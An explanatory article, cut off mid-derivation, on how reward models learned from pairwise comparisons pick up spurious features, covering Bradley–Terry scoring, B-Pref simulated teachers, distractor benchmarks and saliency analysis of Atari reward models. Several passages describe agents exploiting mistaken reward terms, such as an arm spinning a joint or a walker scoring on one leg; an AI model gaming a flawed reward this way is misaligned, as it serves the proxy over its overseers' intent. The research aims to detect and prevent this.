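# Spurious environment features in reward models learned from comparisons

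## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and how irrelevant features get in

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a computer program a task by comparing pieces of its behaviour. A person watches two short recordings and picks the better one, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. A neural network called a reward model learns from these choices to give behaviour a numerical score, and the program is then trained by trial and error until it scores highly. The method suits tasks that people can judge by watching but cannot easily define with a formula.

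A reward model learned from comparisons takes in everything the program senses, and much of that may have no bearing on the task. The model can come to reward a colour, a joint speed or random noise as though it were part of the goal. Researchers call such features spurious. A program trained on a reward that includes them can become very good at the wrong thing.

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a simulated robot, acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives a state (a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds) and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, one number for how good that step was, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting a little less.

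In a video game, the reward can be the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to write a reward function in terms of the robot's sensors.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues filled the gap with a function that a network learns while the agent trains. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) sets out the procedure as four phases that repeat:

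1. The current policy, random at first, acts in the environment, and the program stores segments of what happened. A segment is a short stretch of states and actions with no reward attached.
2. A teacher looks at pairs of segments and answers which of the two is better, or that they are equally good.
3. An optimiser adjusts the reward model until its scores agree with the teacher's answers as well as they can.
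4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's output in place of the missing reward.

Learning a reward from comparisons is appealing because it needs little human feedback. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the segments lasted one or two seconds, and a contractor needed three to five seconds to judge a pair. On a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 such judgements nearly matched agents trained with the real reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, so for the rest the method depended on the reward model's ability to generalise from a small number of answers.

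Those comparisons with "the real reward" were possible because the tasks came with a reward function that the researchers could hide from the agent. Researchers use this hidden function, called the true reward, to grade the agent's final behaviour. They can also use it to replace the person with a simulated teacher, a program that looks up the true reward of both segments and answers based on those values.

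### From choices to scores

A statistical model of paired comparisons, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, links the scores to the choices. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, every item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). An item with twice the strength of its rival wins two times in three. Positive numbers are awkward for a network to produce, so one writes each strength as the exponential of a score that can take any value. For segments, the score R is the sum of the reward model's outputs over all the steps, which gives

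P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two segments' scores. A difference of 0 means even odds, 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring segment is preferred, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. If the segments have equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction. The comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread.

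To fit the network, let y be 1 if the teacher preferred A, 0 if the teacher preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

loss = −[ y · ln P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) · ln P(B preferred to A) ]

If the teacher chose segment A over segment B, the loss is 0.018 when the model scores A higher by 4, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 4.02 when it scores B higher by 4. Lowering the average loss over all comparisons therefore pushes the scores of preferred segments up and those of rejected segments down. To do this, the model can use any input that helps tell preferred segments from rejected ones.

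Teachers also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes err even when one segment is obviously better. Such errors in the answers are label noise, and a learned reward can be spurious even when the teacher makes none.

### What a comparison leaves open

A choice between two segments conveys "at most a single bit of information" (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*), which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Allowing ties raises the maximum to about 1.6 bits. The choice identifies the preferred segment but not the reason for the preference.

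*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated running task, Cheetah-run, whose state normally consists of 17 numbers. In the version known as an extremely noisy environment, random numbers pad the state to a length of 171. Identifying which 17 of the 171 inputs belong to the original task takes about 77 bits, and the reward model must also learn how much each one counts. The smallest budget in the paper was 100 comparisons, which provide at most 100 bits, and in practice fewer, because a comparison whose outcome was easy to guess adds almost no information.

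A causal feature is an input on which the true reward depends. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) drew a causal diagram of preference learning in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In the diagram, the causal features affect the true reward, and the true reward and the teacher's own errors affect the teacher's preference. The irrelevant features do not affect the true reward, but the reward model receives them as input along with the causal features, with no labels to distinguish the two.

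Irrelevant features, or distractors, come in two kinds. An independent distractor has no statistical relation to the true reward, like the padding in Cheetah-run. A correlated distractor goes along with preferred behaviour in the training data, either because it shares a cause with something that matters or because of the way people collected the data. Muslimani and colleagues imagine a household robot that learns to tidy a toy room while its sensors also pick up the room temperature, the noise of children and the colours of the toys. Temperature is presumably independent of good tidying. Colour could be either kind, depending on the data. It is correlated with success if the toys that belong in the box happen to be mostly red, and independent if the colours are randomly mixed.

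As more comparisons are collected, chance matches between an independent distractor and the teacher's preferences average out, but a correlated distractor keeps matching those preferences as long as the comparisons come from the same source.

### A large red box and a small blue one

Hwang and colleagues give a clear example of a correlated feature. A robot arm should learn to pick up a box large enough to hold toys. In every comparison, it handles a large red box in one segment and a small blue box in the other, and the teacher always prefers the segment with the large box. At test time, the robot is given a large blue box and a small red box.

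The simplest possible reward model makes the trouble visible. Let the score be a weight times size plus a weight times colour, and code the features so that the preferred segment leads by 1 in size and by 1 in redness. The difference in score is then the sum of the two weights, and the loss depends on nothing else. Three models with the same sum show what that leaves undecided:

| Weight on size | Weight on colour | Training loss | Lead of large blue over small red | Predicted chance that the teacher prefers large blue |
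|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 4 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | −4 | 2% |

These models have the same loss, and a thousand more comparisons of the same two boxes would not distinguish them. More generally, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

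If both weights start at zero, training produces the middle of the three rows. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the difference in its feature. Both differences equal 1, so the weights receive identical steps and stay equal. The resulting model ranks every training pair correctly, but when the colours swap it gives the two boxes exactly the same score.

Suppose only the coding changes, so that size runs from 0 to 1 and colour from −1 to +1. The preferred segment then leads by 1 in size and by 2 in redness. Each step of gradient descent adds twice as much to the colour weight as to the size weight, so the weights come out in the ratio 1 to 2. A training lead of 4 requires weights of 0.8 and 1.6, because 0.8 × 1 + 1.6 × 2 = 4. In the swapped pair, the large blue box has a lead of 0.8 × 1 − 1.6 × 2 = −2.4, so the model gives it an 8% chance of being preferred and ranks the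 pair wrongly. Colour supplies four fifths of the training lead because doubling the scale of the input also doubled its weight. This follows entirely from the choice of units, which few people would think of as an assumption about boxes.

The toy case is an example of a more general result. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear model can classify all its data correctly, gradient descent on this type of loss moves towards the max-margin solution. Roughly, this solution has the smallest weights that still get every example right by a fixed distance. It favours inputs with a large scale because they need only a small weight to produce that distance.

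A few exceptions in the data may not fix this. If one comparison in ten showed a large blue box beating a small red one, size would be the only single feature to fit every answer, but the model could still rely on colour. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tested a situation of this form in ordinary classification, which for a linear model involves the same mathematics. One input always equalled the correct label. Another, ten times larger in scale, agreed with the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples, and 298 further inputs were noise. The trained model got every training example right, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than chance, on test data where the larger input agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had relied on the misleading input for most of the training examples and used the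 noise to memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues saw the same dependence in neural networks, although the size of the effect in their main experiment was due largely to the misleading input's greater scale.

Reward models for text have a similar fault with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found length-related bias in all five models they tested. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them.

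### Agreement by luck

Independent distractors have no link to the teacher's choices, but they can mislead a reward model when there are many of them. The padded form of Cheetah-run has 171 − 17 = 154. For each distractor, we can compute the difference between the two segments in every comparison and correlate it with the teacher's answers. The true correlation is zero, but the correlation measured over n comparisons typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 comparisons. Most of the 154 features will look irrelevant, but those with the largest chance correlations will look relevant.

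A common rule of thumb estimates how far out the unluckiest one lies. Since a feature can mislead in either direction, count 2 × 154 = 308 chances. The largest chance correlation is then roughly

√(2 ln 308 / n)

or about 0.34 for 100 comparisons and 0.11 for 1,000. This is an approximation, and it runs a little high. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out the distribution of this maximum for large samples. For p independent features, n times the square of the largest correlation lies near 2 ln p − ln ln p, and with p = 154 that gives 0.29 and 0.09.

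Whether a correlation of 0.3 is large depends on how strongly the real features correlate with the teacher's answers. Suppose the true reward were an equally weighted sum of ten independent, normally distributed features. Each would correlate with the teacher's answers at about 0.25. After 100 comparisons, the most strongly correlated noise feature would typically show a higher correlation than the average real feature. After 1,000, the real features would have clearly higher correlations than the noise features.

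A network can also combine its inputs, which makes chance correlations a bigger problem. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 60 samples and either 800 or 6,400 variables. The largest chance correlation grows with the number of variables, and the best combination of four unrelated variables can correlate very highly with the target. In the Cheetah-run case, a linear model with 154 noise weights and only 100 comparisons to satisfy has more unknowns than equations, so some setting of those weights reproduces all of the teacher's answers without using any causal features. With 1,000 comparisons, that is practically impossible. Collecting more comparisons is therefore a real remedy, though it takes a lot of work when a person has to supply them.

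### What optimisation does to a small error

A reward model that relies slightly on the wrong input still predicts most comparisons correctly, and the error would stay small if the model were used only for prediction. But the fourth phase of the loop searches for behaviour that maximises the model's output, and it can increase that output through a mistaken term just as well as through a correct one.

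Suppose a learned reward equals progress on the task, between 0 and 1, plus 0.1 times the speed of some joint. In the recorded segments the joint speed never exceeds 1, so the mistaken term adds at most 0.1 and rarely changes which segment scores higher. But a policy that spins the joint at speed 20 collects 2 per step from that term alone, while the best behaviour in the recordings collects 1.1. Training will find this policy if the robot's body permits it. The comparisons could not teach the reward model to penalise the spinning, because no segment showed it. This difference between the states the reward model was trained on and those it later scores is a distribution shift, and here the optimisation creates it. Tien and colleagues observed almost exactly this in a simulated arm that learned to spin instead of reaching for its target.

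Some training methods penalize the policy, with strength β, for moving away from a reference policy, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. For single-step tasks, Lamparth and colleagues give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty, in which the probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward / β). With β at 0.1, a mistaken bonus of 0.5 therefore multiplies the relative odds of a response by e⁵, or about 148.

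Pure noise behaves differently, because the agent cannot influence it. If the reward model has put weight on the noise padding in Cheetah-run, the harm is mostly random variation in the reward. For example, if each of the 154 noise inputs has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.1, together they move the reward up and down by about 0.1 × √154 ≈ 1.2 at every step. That would obscure a progress signal between 0 and 1 and slow down learning. The agent can still exploit the noise if a nonlinear reward model has tied it to the actions. If the model gives a higher reward for a certain movement whenever a certain random number is high, a policy that sees the same number can learn to make that movement at those times.

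The teacher keeps judging new segments from the current policy, which is a partial safeguard. Once the agent starts whirling, whirling appears in the comparisons and the teacher can reject it. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all comparisons at the start of training, the agent in the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless repeating volleys. But new comparisons help only if they contain the missing contrast. In a world where every large box is red, the robot can collect segments indefinitely without producing the pair that would reveal the mistake.

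The usual check on a trained model also fails to catch the problem. It measures how many comparisons the model predicts correctly from a set held out of training. The held-out pairs come from the same recordings, with the same red boxes and the same moderate joint speeds, so a model that relies on a spurious feature can still predict nearly all of them correctly. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for the combination of low test error and poor behaviour after optimisation.

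## Simulated teachers and how they measure robustness

Accuracy on held-out comparisons may not reveal a spurious feature, so researchers train an agent on the learned reward and observe its behavior. This requires many answers from a teacher. Muslimani and colleagues compared six versions of a learning algorithm on Walker-walk, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk. They ran each version 14 times and allowed 4,000 comparisons per run, for a total of 336,000 answers. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported, a person would need between 280 and 470 hours for this one task. Answers from one run can't simply be reused in the next, because each agent produces its own recordings.

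Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues say that so much of this research relies on synthetic feedback because user studies are costly and complex. A simulated teacher answers instantly and costs almost nothing. It follows a published rule, so other laboratories can repeat the experiment with the same teacher. Its true reward is also known, so researchers can use it to grade the agent, whereas they can't directly observe a person's reward function.

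### Building an imperfect teacher

The best-known teacher of this kind comes from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for comparing preference-based algorithms. It starts from a perfect teacher called Oracle, which sums the true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. Earlier studies had mostly tested their methods on such a teacher. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and added five adjustable faults.

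Random choice and short-sightedness enter through one formula. For two segments A and B of H steps each, the teacher prefers A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β · G(A)) / [exp(β · G(A)) + exp(β · G(B))]

where G(A) = Σ γ^(H − t) · r(t), summed over the steps t = 1 to H of segment A

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but with the true reward r in place of the learned one. The simulated teacher draws its answer at random with the resulting probability. The constant β sets how closely the choice follows the reward. When β is 0, the teacher picks either segment with equal probability, and as β grows without limit, the probability that it picks the segment with the higher G approaches 1.

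When the constant γ is below 1, the teacher is short-sighted and gives early steps less weight than late ones, as a person might who mainly remembers the end of a clip. At γ = 0.9, the first step of a 50-step segment has less than 1% of the weight of the last step, and the final ten steps have about 65% of the total weight. Suppose one robot walks for 40 steps and then lies on the floor for ten, while another lies on the floor for 40 steps and then walks for ten. With one point per step of walking, the first earns 40 and the second 10. The teacher's weighted totals are about 3.4 and 6.5, so it prefers the second.

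The remaining faults are mistakes, skipped pairs and ties. The full procedure for one query runs as follows:

1. If the better of the two segments earns less than a threshold δ_skip, the teacher discards the pair, since neither shows the desired behaviour.
2. If the two sums differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, the teacher answers that the segments are equally good.
3. Otherwise, the teacher draws a preference from the formula.
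4. With probability ε, it reverses that preference.

Lee and colleagues changed one thing at a time to isolate its effect, which gave six teachers:

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always picks the larger sum |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Favours segments that end well |
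| Skip | δ_skip > 0 | Discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
| Equal | δ_equal > 0 | Declares ties |

An appendix to the paper prints ε = 0 for Mistake, which would make it identical to Oracle and is presumably a misprint.

The thresholds for Skip and Equal are both 10% of the reward the current policy earns on average over the length of a segment, so they change with the agent's performance. With 50-step segments, a policy that earns 400 in a 1,000-step episode averages 20 per segment, and the threshold is 2. Once the policy earns 800, the threshold is 4.

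### One query, worked through

Let segment A earn 12 and segment B earn 10, a difference of 2. Oracle always chooses A. Stoc chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. A teacher that combined this randomness with a 10% flip rate could arrive at A in two ways. It could draw A and leave it alone, or draw B and reverse it:

0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 ≈ 0.80

This combined teacher isn't one of the six, though Lee and colleagues say it is easy to build with their program. The Mistake teacher alone would choose A 90% of the time. The Equal teacher would choose A while the policy earns 400 per episode, because the difference just reaches the threshold, but would label the same pair a tie once the policy earns 800.

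If A had earned 20 instead of 12, Stoc would almost never get the answer wrong, but Mistake would still be wrong one time in ten. The loss function assumes that errors become rare as the difference grows, as Stoc's do. When Mistake reverses an obvious answer, a correct reward model incurs a very large loss on that comparison, and training pushes it toward some other explanation of the answer. Mistake also errs more often than the teacher Christiano and colleagues modeled. They assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, and half of random answers are right by luck, so their teacher was wrong only 5% of the time.

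The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward in the task raises the difference between A and B to 4, so Stoc chooses A 98% of the time even though the teacher hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues rescaled the two thresholds because reward scales differ between tasks, but they kept β at 1 throughout, so Stoc's error rate varies from task to task.

### PEBBLE and the 2021 results

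B-Pref has four tasks. In Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a two-legged and a four-legged robot learn to walk. In Button Press and Sweep Into, from the Meta-world collection, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. The agent receives numbers describing the robot and its surroundings, not camera images. The teacher answers between 500 and 2,000 queries in the walking tasks, and 10,000 or 20,000 in the arm tasks.

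The score for the walking tasks is a ratio:

normalised return = average return of the preference-trained agent / average return of an agent trained on the true reward

A score of 1 means that the agent performed as well with a reward learned from comparisons as with the true reward. For the robot arm tasks, Lee and colleagues used the success rate instead. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the middle half of the results, so that one lucky or failed run could not distort the score.

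They tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Three of the same four researchers who ran the tests had introduced PEBBLE a few months earlier in *PEBBLE* (2021), and a lot of later work built on it, including that of Muslimani and colleagues.

In PEBBLE, the agent explores before the teacher answers any queries. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a teacher can convey little by comparing such movements. The agent therefore trains on an artificial reward, the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has visited. This reward is high in unfamiliar states, so the agent learns varied behaviour.

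After exploration, PEBBLE improves the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience many times. This saves a lot of simulation, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recomputes all of them after every update. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) consider the computation this relabelling requires to be the method's main limitation.

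The B-Pref version of PEBBLE trains three reward models on the same teacher answers. It draws a batch of random segment pairs, uses each model to predict which segment the teacher will prefer, and sends the teacher the pairs on which the predictions differ most.

*PEBBLE* reports that 1,400 queries to a simulated teacher were enough to match SAC trained on the true reward in the original experiments. In B-Pref, PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, by a wide margin on the robot arm tasks. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose answers are never wrong, and often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Softening the labels, so that a definite preference counted as 0.95 instead of 1, hardly helped with the Mistake teacher.

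On Quadruped-walk, Equal and Skip were more useful teachers than Oracle, plausibly because Oracle does not treat near-ties as ties. If two segments earn 20.00 and 20.01, Oracle still picks a winner, and the reward model has to separate them, for which an irrelevant input may work as well as a relevant one. On the same task, asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain worked better than asking about random pairs, even though Equal labeled more of the uncertain pairs as ties.

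These results from 2021 provide little evidence about distractors because the robots' inputs contained no added irrelevant features. In B-Pref, robustness means tolerance of label noise. Lee and colleagues list the robustness of learned rewards in changed environments among the questions they did not explore.

Abdelkareem and colleagues describe B-Pref as the first benchmark for evaluating these algorithms consistently without expensive human feedback, but later researchers have mostly kept Oracle and left out the faults. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, found that Oracle was the field's most commonly used teacher. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, still call labels scripted from the true reward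 "common practice". Muslimani and colleagues mention B-Pref's imperfect teachers but exclude them to study distractors alone.

### Testing a learner with distractors

A distractor test adds irrelevant features to the state of a standard task whose true reward is known. For independent distractors, Muslimani and colleagues drew each added number afresh from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They chose in advance how much of the state would be noise, and used 90% for the padded Cheetah-run.

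A correlated distractor must accompany preferred behaviour while the reward model learns, and that link must break at test time. The red and blue boxes of Hwang and colleagues follow this design. If the link held at test time, a reward model that relied entirely on colour would pass.

Training then follows the usual loop, with a teacher that answers queries using the true reward. At regular intervals, the researcher freezes the policy and measures its true return. Muslimani and colleagues trained for a million steps and ran ten evaluation episodes every 5,000 steps, giving a learning curve of about 200 points.

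They summarised each curve in two numbers. The final return shows how well the agent behaves at the end of training. The area under the curve also reflects how quickly it got there. Dividing the area by the length of training turns it into an average return, which is easier to read. Three invented agents show why a test needs both numbers:

| Course of training over a million steps | Final return | Average return over training |
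|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 800 by step 200,000 and stays there | 800 | 720 |
| Rises steadily to 800 by step 800,000 and stays there | 800 | 480 |
| Rises to 800 by step 200,000, holds until 600,000, then falls steadily to 200 | 200 | 600 |

Final return alone can't distinguish the fast learner from the slow one. Ranking by area under the learning curve alone puts the agent that went wrong above the slow learner, although that agent ends with a quarter of the slow learner's return. A policy might produce a curve like that agent's if it improves at first and then starts exploiting a mistaken term in the reward model.

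Training runs differ a good deal even with identical settings, so Muslimani and colleagues repeated each experiment 5 or 14 times. They compared the averages with a one-tailed Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods' results to vary by different amounts. The test estimates how likely a lead of the observed size would be if the new method had no real advantage, and they counted a lead as significant if that probability was at most 5%.

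A low return in such a test can have causes other than a bad reward model. The policy also receives the padded state, so it must learn to ignore the padding even if the reward is perfect. The padding is likely to impair PEBBLE's exploration too. In padded Cheetah-run, the 154 noise features alone put two typical states about √(2 × 154) ≈ 17.5 apart, whatever the robot is doing, so the distance between states is a much weaker sign of whether the agent's behaviour is new.

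The remedy is a control agent that sees the same padded state but trains on the true reward. If the control does well and the preference-trained agent does badly, the problem comes from learning from comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues ran such controls with SAC and with a variant of SAC designed to filter out noise. B-Pref's normalised return would serve the same purpose if the agent whose return is the denominator also has to handle the distractors.

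### What a reward-reading teacher cannot show

All five faults in the B-Pref teacher operate on the true reward. Stoc's errors depend on the difference in reward between the two segments, Myopic's depend on when the reward arrives, and Mistake's are random. Nothing in the recordings except the rewards can influence the teacher's answer, so adding 154 noise features or painting every large box red doesn't change it.

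A distractor test with this teacher therefore measures how a learner handles irrelevant inputs when the labels don't depend on them. This is useful because it rules out the teacher as the source of a spurious feature, but people can be distracted too. If a person judging the toy-room robot slightly likes red boxes, colour becomes correlated with their answers even when it is independent of good tidying, and collecting more answers from the same person strengthens the link. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studies teachers whose errors depend on features in this way.

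The true reward is also only a proxy for what people want. *PEBBLE* describes a simulated walker that got top scores under the benchmark's reward while moving on one leg. A simulated teacher that used that reward would not have corrected the gait, but with 200 answers from a person, the walker learned to use both legs.

People also don't necessarily add up reward over a clip. In an experiment for *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants judged 50 pairs of segments after being trained to compare either summed reward, as the B-Pref teacher does, or regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Reward functions learned from the regret-trained group led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those from an untrained group, while training people to sum the reward gave comparatively poor results. A human study in *A Descriptive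 and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's preferences also depend on what they believe the agent is capable of, which the formula doesn't include.

Metcalf and colleagues measured how much these differences affect the trained agent, using the Walker robot, which had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged every pair, and the majority decided the label. Each of the three tasks had ten rounds of 200 pairs, so this took about 300,000 judgements. The table gives normalised returns, averaged over the stated period, with the human-taught agent first and the Oracle-taught agent second. The first row comes from a separate test in which both teachers had labelled the same pairs.

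| Period | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps after one round of labels | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
| Whole run | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.48 / 0.53 |

People taught better than the Oracle at the start, when the robot's movements were mostly random. Up to the last round of labels, at step 190,000, the two gave nearly the same results. After that, the Oracle-taught agents did better, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a robot once its behaviour is close to the target and the remaining differences are hard to see.

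Part of the late gap may come from the grading. The reward that graded both agents also supplied Oracle's answers, so an agent that learned a slightly different idea of walking from people would score lower for it. The recordings provide slight evidence of this, since the human-taught "walk" was really a run, with both feet off the ground at once.

Muslimani and Taylor (2025) argue in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that evaluation with real people is essential, citing the discrepancies that Metcalf and colleagues found. They added a 16-person user study to their simulated tests. Their method, which first trains the reward model to give poor behaviour a low score, worked with both simulated and human teachers. Muslimani and colleagues left human tests in the padded environments to future work, so the evidence for those environments comes entirely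 from a simulated teacher that never saw the noise.

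## Gridworlds and Atari games: reward models that used the wrong cue

Reward models can learn spurious features even when the labels are as good as they can be, so the small amount of information a comparison gives about a whole segment cannot fully explain the problem. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) recorded a skilled agent and trained each reward model by regression to predict the true reward at every step, with no comparisons and no teacher. This should give a more accurate reward than noisy human judgements do, yet two of the three reward models in the paper relied on the wrong cue.

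Michaud and colleagues wanted to find such faults by examining the reward model before training a policy on it, because a policy's low return can have other causes. They also expected the reward to be easier to understand than the policy, since "get to the airport" is simpler than the list of turns needed to get there. To their knowledge, nobody had previously applied neural network interpretability methods to reward functions.

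### How a saliency map works

A saliency map shades each input by how strongly it affects a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂R/∂x of the predicted reward R with respect to each input x, computed for a step from state s to state s′. A pixel is bright on the map if a small change to its brightness in the input would change the predicted reward a lot. Tien and colleagues later drew gradient maps for simulated robots.

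The gradient describes only small changes around one input, so it can mislead. Suppose the predicted reward is 1 / (1 + exp(−(10x − 5))), where x is the brightness of a single pixel. The reward depends only on this pixel, and darkening it from 1 to 0 lowers the reward from 0.99 to 0.01. But the gradient is 2.5 at x = 0.5 and only 0.07 at x = 1, so the pixel would look almost 40 times less important on a gradient map drawn at full brightness than on one drawn at half brightness.

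An occlusion map makes larger changes, blurring one region of the image at a time and recording how much the predicted reward shifts. This suits video games, where the things that matter are blocks of pixels and a single pixel has little effect. Michaud and colleagues used gradients for small grids and blurring for games. They also tried several more elaborate techniques, which performed poorly.

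### The goal that disappears

The first environment, CoinFlipGoal, is a grid of 11 × 11 greyscale pixels. A goal block appears at random in the top left or the bottom right, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The reward model receives the images from before and after each step.

The true rule needs both images. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so the second image no longer shows where the goal was. The program therefore checks whether the agent's position in the second image was a goal block in the first. But the gradient was large almost only for pixels in the second image, so the network could not be following this rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in the second image and 1 otherwise.

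In CoinFlipGoal the shortcut works perfectly. There is one goal, and it vanishes only when the agent covers it. An empty screen is thus a correlated distractor in its purest form. To separate the two rules, Michaud and colleagues constructed steps that CoinFlipGoal never produces and fed them to the reward model:

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, not reached (as in training) | 0 | about 0 |
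| One goal, just reached (as in training) | 1 | about 1 |
| Goal deleted from the grid | 0 | about 1 |
| Two goals, one just reached | 1 | about 0 |
| Two goals, neither reached | 0 | slightly negative |
| Many goals, one just reached | 1 | strongly negative |

The guess was nearly right, but a network following the shortcut exactly would have output 0 in the last two rows, and this one didn't. It had learned to subtract something when goals were visible.

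Michaud and colleagues trained an agent on this reward in TwoGoals, an environment with a second goal, and it earned almost the same return as an agent trained on the true reward. The reward values had changed, but reaching a goal scored about 0 and every other step scored slightly less, so heading for a goal was still the best thing to do.

The paper's one example of outright failure is a thought experiment. If touching a certain object deleted all goals from the grid, the learned reward would then be about 1 at every step for the rest of the episode, so the agent would go straight to the object and earn a true return of 0. The argument is convincing, but the paper doesn't include an experiment that trains such an agent.

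### The score on the screen

The other two reward models were for Atari games, where the true reward was 1 whenever the player scored and 0 otherwise. The network received the four latest frames. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the occlusion map mostly highlighted the ball, which is sensible. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it highlighted the score display.

Seaquest and Breakout both display a score, but they update it at different times. Seaquest updates the display in the same frame in which the player earns the point, so a reward model can predict the reward by detecting that some pixels in the display have changed, without reading the digits or learning anything about the game. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to help predict the reward, so the reward model has to learn about the game itself.

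When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became very noisy. They then trained policies for ten million steps with and without the display, always using reward models that had learned with it:

| Game | Score display | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
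| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Without the display, the agent with the noisy Seaquest reward lost 24% of its return, while the agent with the intact Breakout reward lost 37%. If the damage to the predictions had carried over to behaviour, the Seaquest agent should have lost more. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so the policies had been using it too. The paper gives one figure per setting and no spread, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Still, there is no sign that the map identified the reward model that would train the worse policy.

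In Breakout, the reward model's map looked right and its predictions remained accurate, but with the display shown, the agent trained on this model reached only 39% of the return achieved with the true reward. This may be because the model had learned from a skilled player's recordings, which look quite different from a beginner's games.

### Large changes that do not matter

Michaud and colleagues concluded that their methods could show which inputs affect a reward model's output but could not predict the effect on a policy. A saliency map weights all changes in output equally, even though some changes in reward matter more to the policy than others. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states alters what the agent does, even though the change in output may be tiny.

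A standard result on reward shaping makes the point more sharply. Take any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over an episode of T steps, the additions cancel in pairs:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summed over t = 0 to T − 1

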